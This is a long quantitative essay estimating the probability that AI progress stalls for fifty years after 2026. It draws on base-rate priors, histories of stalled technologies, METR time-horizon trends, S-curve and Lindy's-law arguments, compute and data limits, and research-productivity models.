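In 2021, Tom Davidson, who worked at the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to repair the rule for forecasts about AI. He was estimating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, not the chance of a stall. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

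Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, starts with Laplace's rule, counting each year of research as a trial. By the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% with months as trials instead of years.

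Davidson's revision makes the rule's implicit assumptions explicit. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, while Davidson preferred a value between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as a central figure. If the first-trial probability is 1/m, the chance of success in the next year after N failures is 1/(N + m). When the first-trial probability is low, early failures change the estimate little. With m at 300, those 64 failures lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

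The formula assumes one "virtual success", an imaginary observation that represents the forecaster's belief before the first trial. Laplace's rule amounts to one virtual success and one virtual failure. Davidson explains in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that with fewer virtual successes, real failures lower the estimate faster. The forecaster also chooses when the trials begin and what counts as a trial. Davidson tried calendar years, percentage increases in researcher-years, and percentage increases in computing power. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

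Davidson's overall estimates of the probability of AGI were 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). These figures are now of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how good AI systems were or how fast they were improving. AI could improve every year until 2100 and still fall short of AGI, so the 80% chance of no AGI by then was not a forecast of a stall.

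The method is easy to apply to stalls. With a first-trial probability of 1/10 for a stalled decade and one virtual success, the probability that the next five decades all stall, after seven without a stall, is 0.005%. With Laplace's 1/2 and half a virtual success, it is 0.03%. But Davidson's reassurance about assuming a constant chance per trial doesn't carry over. For AGI, models that required several steps in sequence gave probabilities within a factor of two of the simpler model's after a few decades. A stall lasting the whole period requires five stalled decades in a row, so its probability depends heavily on how much one stalled decade raises the chance of another. Other technologies are the obvious place to look for evidence on that, since some of them did stop for decades.

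### Technologies that stopped improving

| Technology | High point | What followed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of crewed jets | Record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976 | No faster official record in 50 years | Heat, cost, little demand |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Concorde in service from 1976 to 2003 | No service for 23 years | Fuel cost, noise rules |
| Crewed Moon landings | Six landings from 1969 to 1972 | None for 54 years | Cost, lost political demand |
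| Nuclear power | About 17% of world electricity in the mid-1990s | About 9% in 2024 | Construction cost, regulation, public opposition |
| New antibiotic classes | Most classes now in use on the market by 1962 | Almost no major new class until 2000 | Harder discovery, poor returns |
| Processor clock speed | 3.8 GHz in 2004, up from 0.1 GHz in 1994 | About 6 GHz in 2024 | Heat |

Two of these cases have lasted fifty years, and both began abruptly when the technology was doing well. The speed record had risen nearly fivefold between 1939 and 1976, and the last Moon landing came only three and a half years after the first. A particular measure can therefore stall for a long time even after fast recent progress. Clock speed counts here as a slowdown rather than a stall, because it kept rising a little.

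Some other technologies have improved for as long as anyone has kept records. The cost of a given amount of computing has fallen more than a billionfold since the Second World War. Solar panels cost over $100 per watt in 1976 and about 40 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. None of these costs fell at a steady rate. Solar prices barely moved for several years in the 2000s, when manufacturers were short of purified silicon, and then fell steeply again.

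In most of the stalls in the table, one measure stopped improving while other parts of the field advanced. The crewed speed record has stood since 1976, but an uncrewed NASA research craft flew about three times as fast in 2004. The fuel that new airliners burned for the same work also fell by almost half between the late 1960s and the mid-2010s. Nobody returned to the Moon's surface, but the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit fell roughly twentyfold between the Space Shuttle and SpaceX's Falcon 9. Chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds, so they put several processors on one chip, and computers kept getting faster. Chemists improved existing families of antibiotics during the long gap between new families.

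An AI stall lasting the whole fifty years would have to affect the whole field, so records for a single measure overstate the risk. But counting progress on any measure can understate it. Grace observes that when progress slows on one measure, it is always speeding up on some other, so someone looking for an improving measure can find one in almost any field. Aviation has made real progress since 1976, but not in how quickly passengers can cross the Atlantic.

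### Whether the same causes could stop AI

Physical limits constrained processor clock speed the most. Faster switching made chips too hot, and chipmakers couldn't find an affordable fix, however much they spent. AI depends on chips and electricity, so it could face similar limits. But the limit on clock speed blocked only one way of making computers faster, and engineers had others. AI progress would stop altogether only if limits blocked better algorithms, better training data and cheaper hardware at about the same time.

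Cost is a more plausible cause of a stall. Only fourteen Concordes carried paying passengers, and airlines found that most people preferred a cheap ticket to a short flight. NASA's share of the US federal budget peaked at over 4% in 1966 and is now below 0.5%. The largest AI training runs are also very expensive, but AI developers can fall back on making existing models cheaper, whereas NASA had no smaller, cheaper kind of Moon landing to fall back on. Whether spending will keep producing progress as ideas get harder to find is a separate question about research productivity.

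Regulation held back supersonic flight partly because it had so few routes. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed much of Concorde's potential market. One country's rules didn't stop nuclear power worldwide. Construction became slow and very expensive in the United States, where two new reactors in Georgia cost about $35 billion, but China kept building. AI developers can move or work in several countries, so one country's rules probably wouldn't stop them either.

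Lost demand seems the least likely cause of an AI stall for now. After American astronauts won the race to the Moon, few voters wanted to pay for a seventh landing. Doctors hold the best new antibiotics in reserve to slow resistance, so a valuable drug can earn very little. Achaogen went bankrupt in 2019, less than a year after US regulators approved its new antibiotic. AI companies could also earn little from their advances if rivals matched each one too quickly. But buyers do pay for small improvements in software, and the expert systems of the 1980s lost their customers because they were costly to maintain, not because demand for the work disappeared.

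AI looks more like solar panels, chips and sequencing machines, which kept improving for a long time, than like Concorde or Apollo. Those technologies are made in large numbers, with frequent new versions, and each improvement finds buyers before the next one is ready. This resemblance is at most weak evidence that AI will keep improving, because antibiotics also had a mass market and many competing developers, yet new classes stopped appearing for almost forty years.

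### Choosing the cases

Six of the nine technologies in the table stalled or slowed badly, and two had a stall of fifty years. Applying Laplace's rule to these counts gives a worthless estimate of AI's chance of a fifty-year stall, (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) or 27%, because the technologies are famous for having stopped or for having kept going. People write less about technologies that improved at a middling pace and then slowed a little.

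Experts make the same mistake. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, gains from better algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. Thompson (2021) notes in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that the evidence came from progress in one kind of program, linear solvers. Davidson lists several fast successes, such as the path from the discovery of the strong nuclear force to the first nuclear power plant, and admits that the list has a selection bias. Grace recommends favoring competitions over retrospective surveys, and favoring problems that people singled out before anyone knew how much progress there would be.

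Even with an unbiased sample, an estimate depends on which set of past cases the sample comes from. AI belongs to many such sets, and they imply different probabilities. This is called the reference class problem. Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2100 as at least 7% when treating AGI as an ambitious goal of a serious research field, and 25% when treating it as a mathematical conjecture waiting for a proof. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheaply turning lead into gold. For estimating the chance of a stall, AI could count as a kind of software, a general-purpose technology like electricity, or an expensive prestige project, and someone who already has an opinion will find one of these more natural than the others.

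The chance of a stall depends on the starting date as well as the class. A whole-period stall has to begin at the end of 2026, so the relevant question is how often a technology that was still improving was about to stop for fifty years. Suppose someone had asked at the end of every year from 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, to 1976 whether aircraft speed was about to stop increasing for fifty years. The correct answer would have been "no" 73 times and "yes" once. Even a technology that eventually stalled for fifty years therefore gives a rate of only about 1.4% when the starting date is random, though the 74 answers come from one history and are far from independent.

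A better study would fix a list of technologies that were improving in, say, 1970, choose a measure of progress for each before looking at the results, and follow all of them to 2020. The list would need to be long, because even if n unrelated technologies all avoided a fifty-year stall, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/(n + 2) chance of having one. Bringing that estimate down to 1% would take 98 technologies without such a stall.

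## Measured trends and how long they last

Other technologies have stalled for fifty years, but their history doesn't show how fast AI is moving now. Several groups measure that speed, and their latest figures are high, so a stall lasting all fifty years would have to begin with every measured trend breaking abruptly at once. The chance of that depends on how long such trends last, which is harder to measure than the trends themselves.

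### Growth rates in late 2026

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI are growing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the price of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January, METR (2026) recalculated how quickly its time horizons were growing.

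| Quantity | Change per year | Length of record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | about 1.5× | six decades | Genewein and colleagues |
| Spending on computing hardware | about 2.5× | a decade | Genewein and colleagues |
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 4× | a decade | Genewein and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× to 6× | about a decade | Genewein and colleagues |
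| Price of a fixed benchmark score | falls about 13× | three years in detail, five roughly | Roodman and Bye |
| Task length at 50% success | 3.6× since 2019, 6.9× since 2023 | seven years | METR |

The growth rates of these inputs multiply. A developer who spends 2.5 times as much as last year on hardware that delivers 1.5 times as much computing per dollar gets 3.75 times as much computing, which is close to the growth of the largest training runs. If algorithms also become three times as efficient, that computing does 11.25 times as much as last year's. Genewein and colleagues call this the growth of effective compute and round it down to 10×. With the higher estimate of algorithmic efficiency, it would be 22.5×. They warn that every factor is uncertain, hardware perhaps least, and that the errors compound.

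Nobody expects tenfold annual growth to continue until 2076, which would multiply the starting level by 10⁵⁰. Growth will slow long before then, but that alone would not be a stall. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending on hardware stopped growing tomorrow, better chips and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that minimum rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Within a year or two, the falling cost would rule out a stall lasting the whole period, even if nobody ever trained a better model.

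Gains in algorithmic efficiency come largely from many small changes instead of a few breakthroughs. A field that depended on one great idea per decade could easily go a long time without one, but thousands of engineers seem less likely to stop finding small improvements all at once, unless they lose their funding or their permission to work.

Prices show a similar trend. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent. Prices fell by an average of 47% a quarter, somewhat more slowly for game puzzles and somewhat faster for mathematics. The full report on the same data, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), has detailed measurements from 2023 onward, and coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to late 2021.

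But the price of any one level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages. Roodman and Bye found that it fell 66% a quarter at first (75× a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7× a year). They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. If capability froze at the end of 2026, no new levels would appear, and extrapolating the 13× average would overstate how fast prices would fall. Even 4.7× a year is a rapid decline, though, and the rate would have to drop almost to zero for AI to stall.

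### How fast task lengths are growing

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 revision, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, left the doubling time since 2019 almost unchanged at 196.5 days but shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Changing the mix of tasks therefore raised the estimated growth rate since 2023 by about a quarter.

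Other estimates also show growth speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. Its horizons run from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so the two tests agree much better on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are.

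The fast pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a slower rate from 2026 or 2027. The prediction is based on the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeeded. Developers could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing budget, but they can't expand it as quickly once it uses a sizable share.

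The twelve-hour figure is the last one that the old set of tasks could support reasonably well, and even it is uncertain, because METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

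### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens at a ceiling. Its usual formula is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t₀ is the turning point, at which the curve has reached half of L and begins to lose pace. Long before t₀ the formula is almost the same as L·e^(k(t − t₀)), a pure exponential.

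The percentage by which an S-curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at 10% of the ceiling and half as high at the turning point. If a time horizon doubles every seven months at first, the turning point is only 22 months away when the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling. At that stage the horizon is still just 10% below the exponential, a gap that current methods could not detect. Even the twofold gap at the turning point would be hard to see in a single measurement, since the top of Cotra's interval for the twelve-hour figure is about twelve times the bottom.

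METR defends its exponential fit by pointing out that, with data from only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It also saw no sign of slowing that would justify fitting a logistic curve. These are fair reasons not to publish a ceiling, but they don't show that there is none, because a logistic curve two years before its turning point would look no different from an exponential.

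### A plateau forecast from February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The best fit put the turning point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. METR had reported that an S-curve's turning point would come only in the distant future.

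The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But much of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues scored the curves. They chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in logarithms, which gives equal percentage errors equal weight. A 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but only six seconds for a model with a one-minute horizon. Scoring in minutes therefore favours a curve that follows the last few models and nearly ignores the early ones, and the horizons of the last few had risen in roughly a straight line. The S-curve also has one more adjustable number than the exponential.

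Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation of why growth might flatten. In their second model, a system's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from training it to reason step by step before answering. Each part follows its own S-curve, with an estimated turning point of 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive to scale, and reasoning then kept the total rising. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off.

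A theorem in the paper shows how the product of several S-curves can look like an exponential. With three curves whose turning points are evenly spaced, all three grow at first, and the product grows at three times the percentage rate of one. After the first flattens, only two are still growing, and later only one. The product's percentage growth slows in steps and then stops, unless someone adds a fourth curve.

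The paper calls continued exponential growth plausible and says that the data can't settle the matter. It acknowledges that it tested its curves on the same points used to fit them, that comparing errors across such different methods isn't fair, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the parts multiply. It aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and it is right on that narrower point.

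The S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and GPT-5, released two months after the turning point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The ceiling must therefore have been below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, already had a horizon of about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the low end of Cotra's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, so the measurements aren't perfectly comparable, but the change seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

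In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Hall of Fame" of mistaken plateaus. Official forecasts of solar power are second, because they predicted year after year that growth would level off, and it continued. United Nations projections of birth rates are third, because they kept predicting that falling rates would flatten. Alexander grants that every exponential flattens eventually, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that this will happen just when someone analyses it.

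This list is biased too, because it contains only plateaus that people called too early. A list of people who extrapolated too far would be at least as long. It would include anyone who expected airliners to keep getting faster after 1976. The February result is also less damaging to the two-part model than to the single S-curve, because the two-part model's levelling wasn't due until the second half of 2026. Opus 4.6 was also well above METR's seven-month trend line. By November, METR's new tasks still showed no general levelling, which counts against the two-part model as well. Its supporters could reply that developers had added a new component by then, and the paper does say that growth continues if breakthroughs do.

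### Kurzweil's chain and Modis's ceiling

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treats that reply as a law of history. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but a successor then builds on it and takes over. The result is "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, so overall progress is exponential even though no single technology's growth is. Ge and colleagues describe nearly the same pattern, but with a fixed number of S-curves.

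The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objects that the chain is itself part of a larger S-curve. He argued in the early 2000s that the overall pace of change was near its peak and would decline. Kurzweil had drawn partly on a list of historical milestones that Modis had compiled, so the two men reached opposite conclusions from some of the same evidence.

Modis's record shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. *The End of the Internet Rush* (2005) used S-curves to argue that the boom in internet use was ending. About a billion people were online then, and about six billion were by 2025. Use leveled off in rich countries, where most people already had access, but billions of people elsewhere had yet to come online.

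Kurzweil's view has the opposite problem, because nothing guarantees that a new technology will take over when the current one reaches its limit. Alexander counts three or four generations of engine behind the airspeed record, each replacing one that had reached its limit. This continued for seventy years, until nobody had enough economic or political reason to pay for another generation.

A whole-period stall would require the current approach to stop producing progress at once and the next to take at least fifty years to arrive. The current approach could stop producing progress, and Genewein and colleagues accept that AI may hit the limits of the current paradigm by the end of the decade. But a limit in 2030 would be too late, since progress before then would already have ruled out a whole-period stall. Recent approaches have also followed each other quickly. Training for reasoning took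 off within two months of when Ge and colleagues think progress in base models began to slow.

### Shorter horizons on real work

Naam challenges the benchmark trend in a different way. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons came from comparing the same models. For the best model of 1 September 2026, a reconstruction from Epoch AI's index gives a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate of roughly 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of roughly 9 minutes.

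Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers tend to avoid messy work because they need tasks that a computer can mark. This is plausible. METR found in its original paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Reinforcement learning has the same bias, since it works best where success is quick to check, which is also where the gains have been largest.

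The ratios are less reliable than they look. The benchmark figures are converted from another index, and METR never measured them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Almost none of the data comes from Anthropic, which Naam criticises for publishing so little.

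If Naam is right that horizons are 133 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks, real work is about seven doublings behind, or four years at one doubling every seven months. That is a big correction to a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 but a small one over fifty years. Naam's claim about growth matters more. If horizons also grow much more slowly on real work, the lag will keep widening, and AI will have had a slowdown that the benchmarks did not show. Even then, horizons on real work would still be growing, and they would have a lot of room to improve, since people do this work every day.

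*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, it says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

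Naam and METR can't both be right about how fast AI is improving in general, unless Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals or the benchmarks have become less representative of real work. They disagree about whether progress is slower or faster than the familiar trend, but neither has found a rate near zero.

### Lindy's law

Someone who distrusts all these models can still use the trend's age to estimate how much longer it will last. Lindy's law holds that a trend of unknown cause should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. Alexander explains this with the example of a visitor passing a geyser. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of a long cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

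The arithmetic follows from one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Call the trend's present age a. It will last at least t more years only if a is less than a/(a + t) of its whole life… and because every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of that is

a/(a + t).

When t equals a, the probability is one half, so a trend's median remaining life equals its present age. The average remaining life is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

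Alexander dates the scaling era, in which developers have improved AI mainly by making models larger, from 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance that it lasts two more years is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts another fifty is 7/57, or 12%.

The 88% is the chance that rapid growth from scaling ends, which is not the same as a stall, because that trend also ends if growth drops to half its present speed or a different method takes over. To estimate whether AI will keep improving at all, it is better to count from 1956, which makes the trend 70 years old, provided that neither AI winter interrupted it. Its chance of lasting to the end of 2076 is then 70/120, or 58%.

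| Start of the clock | Age at end of 2026 | Chance of ending within one year | Chance of lasting fifty more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1/71, or 1.4% | 58% |
| Rise of deep learning, 2012 | 14 | 1/15, or 6.7% | 22% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 | 1/8, or 12.5% | 12% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 1/3, or 33% | 4% |

A stall that lasts the whole fifty years has to begin immediately, so the relevant figure is the chance that the trend ends within one year. That figure is slightly too high, because it includes trends that end as late as, say, November 2027. Progress must then fail to restart for the other 49 years. Lindy's law can estimate that chance too, if we treat the stall as a new trend. A one-year-old stall lasts 49 more years with probability 1/50. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/8 × 1/50, or 0.25%, counting from 2019, and 1/71 × 1/50, or 0.03%,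 counting from 1956.

These results depend heavily on how likely a stalled field is to recover. If the chance is 10% a year, the two figures fall to 0.07% and 0.008%. At 5% a year they are 1% and 0.1%, and at 2% they are 4.6% and 0.5%. The first figure in each pair is probably too high, because it assumes that any end to the scaling trend is a complete stop.

The rule gives a lasting halt a much higher probability because such a halt can begin much later. Counting from 1956, the run of progress has a 40/110 chance of ending by 2066. Under this version of the rule, the probability of a lasting halt is therefore at most 36%, and it is lower if progress might recover.

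### Objections to Lindy's law

The first problem is that the law doesn't specify which start date to use. In the table, the chance of an end within a year differs by a factor of more than twenty between the earliest and latest start dates. Alexander admits that most people date the scaling era "sort of arbitrarily". A forecaster could get nearly any answer by deciding afterwards which advance began the trend. Starting in 1956 fits the definition of a stall best, but it treats seventy years of very different research as a single process.

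It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, as Lindy's law assumes. People ask whether AI will stall because they see that it is booming and expensive, and they would have asked much less often in 1995. If people tend to ask shortly before a boom ends, the law understates the risk. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, and it gives almost the same numbers when each trial is one year.

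The law also fails when someone knows about a limit. For example, it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180. Alexander accepts this and recommends the law only for "conditions of true ignorance". An engineer who understood the engines behind the airspeed record could have worked out roughly where it would stop. AI forecasters have only part of the knowledge they would need to do the same. They know a good deal about the cost of data centres, and spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would be more than 9,000 times larger after a decade, so growth in spending has a foreseeable limit. They know much less about why larger models keep getting better, or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data.

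Alexander's challenge to sceptics is still reasonable. People who predict an early plateau should either explain the mechanism or, if they treat AI as a black box, say why they expect the trend to end sooner than its age suggests. Optimists who are sure of fifty more years of rapid growth should also explain their confidence, because if the trend is counted as seven years old, its age implies only a 12% chance that it will last that long.

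### Evidence from other technologies' trends

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well such trends predict the future, using cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They used only the data available at earlier dates to forecast later costs with several formulas, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well.

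Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production is growing exponentially. If AI companies stopped expanding, costs would keep falling as fast as before under Moore's law, but more and more slowly under Wright's law, because each further doubling of total production would take longer.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, and tested this on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has an error with variance

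K²(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that pile up. The second comes from misjudging the drift, and over long periods it takes over.

For a technology whose cost falls about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of 15%, the formula gives about a 0.6% chance that it will be no cheaper after fifty years if the trend is estimated from twenty years of data. With five years of data, about as long as the record for AI prices, the chance is 8%. Farmer and Lafond found that successive shocks tend to be related, which widens the range of forecasts further. AI prices have fallen so much faster than 10% a year that the same formula would put the chance of their being no lower after fifty years close to zero.

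That near-zero figure deserves little trust. The formula assumes that the underlying drift continues for all fifty years, which it wouldn't in a lasting stall. Most of the tests also covered much shorter periods. Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, so one that had stalled for most of its record was unlikely to be in the sample.

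## What happens to progress when money, chips and researchers stop growing

Recent trends in AI all come from years in which developers spent far more than the year before. Spending can't keep growing that fast for fifty years, and probably can't for ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If that bill grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the industry's recent pace, it would reach about $190 trillion in 2035, while the world economy now produces around $120 trillion a year. At some point AI spending can grow no faster than the economy, and the chance of a stall then depends on how much progress is still possible.

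### Limits around 2030

Every five years, a panel of experts reviews the field for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), and its third report came out in November 2026. One of the twelve takeaways that Smith (2026) lists in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* is that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits on compute and data. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because the returns don't show up in company results or macroeconomic data.

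The panel expects progress to come from different sources and does not forecast a stall. It concludes that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did if the current pace holds.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic about scaling, arguing that investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing on trend until 2030. It considers the most credible causes of a break from trend to be a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers produce AI, such as substantial automation of research. The last of these could speed up progress.

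An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. According to The Decoder, that is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Power would run short first, and then the capacity to make chips. A single site could supply a run with 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a run spread over many sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027, though it needs much of that capacity to serve customers.

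Growth may slow even if the power and chips are available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors raise their spending in steps because the returns are too uncertain to scale up a thousandfold at once. They wait to see what each step earns, and bigger steps take longer to build. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

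So far, spending has grown faster than that argument implied. It started from growth of 2.2-fold a year at OpenAI, but the company then planned to triple its spending in 2026. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument still seems right in direction, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Data is another limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. A model that trains naively on its own output tends to get worse. But a model can also use extra computing to find a better answer than it would normally give, and that answer can then be used to train its successor. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in much this way. Practice in simulated environments also produces data. These methods all use a lot of computing, so the shortage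 of text partly becomes a need for more chips and power.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard model of what research produces from a given amount of effort. Let A be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms, and let S be research effort, which covers the researchers and whatever they need for their experiments. Then

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β).

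Here θ is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly growth responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, constant effort produces exponential growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

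The best-known evidence that β is above zero is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen. The growth produced by a given amount of research had therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

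These figures give a value for β. When effort and technology both grow at steady rates and λ is 1, β equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of technology. Effort in chip research grew about 7% a year and chip density about 35%, so β was about 0.2. Bloom and the other economists put it at about 3 for the whole economy. Chip research needed many more researchers over time, but by this measure its gains were unusually large for the effort added.

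For AI, the value of β depends on what counts as effort. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If effort means computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, β is about 0.9. If effort means the number of researchers, and that number grows by, say, 30% a year, β is about 0.24. A range from 0.2 to 1 therefore seems reasonable, though nobody has measured β well.

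### Fifty years of flat effort

Now suppose that research effort stops growing at the end of 2026 and stays exactly where it is. With S constant, the model has a simple solution:

A(t) = A(0)·(1 + β·g·t)^(1/β),

where g is today's growth rate and t is the number of years. The reason is that A^β then rises by the same amount every year. Progress turns from an exponential into a power of time, so it keeps slowing but never stops.

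If efficiency now triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The table shows the result after fifty years and includes the economy-wide value of β as a pessimistic extreme.

| β | Total gain in efficiency by 2076 | Equivalent time at today's pace | Gain in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 250,000-fold | 11 years | 10% |
| 0.5 | about 800-fold | 6 years | 4% |
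| 1 | 56-fold | 4 years | 2% |
| 3.1 | 5-fold | 1.5 years | 0.6% |

This is a severe slowdown. At β = 1, the progress that now takes about four years would take half a century. But no row counts as a whole-period stall, because the gains come early. Even in the bottom row, efficiency rises by about 60% in the first year.

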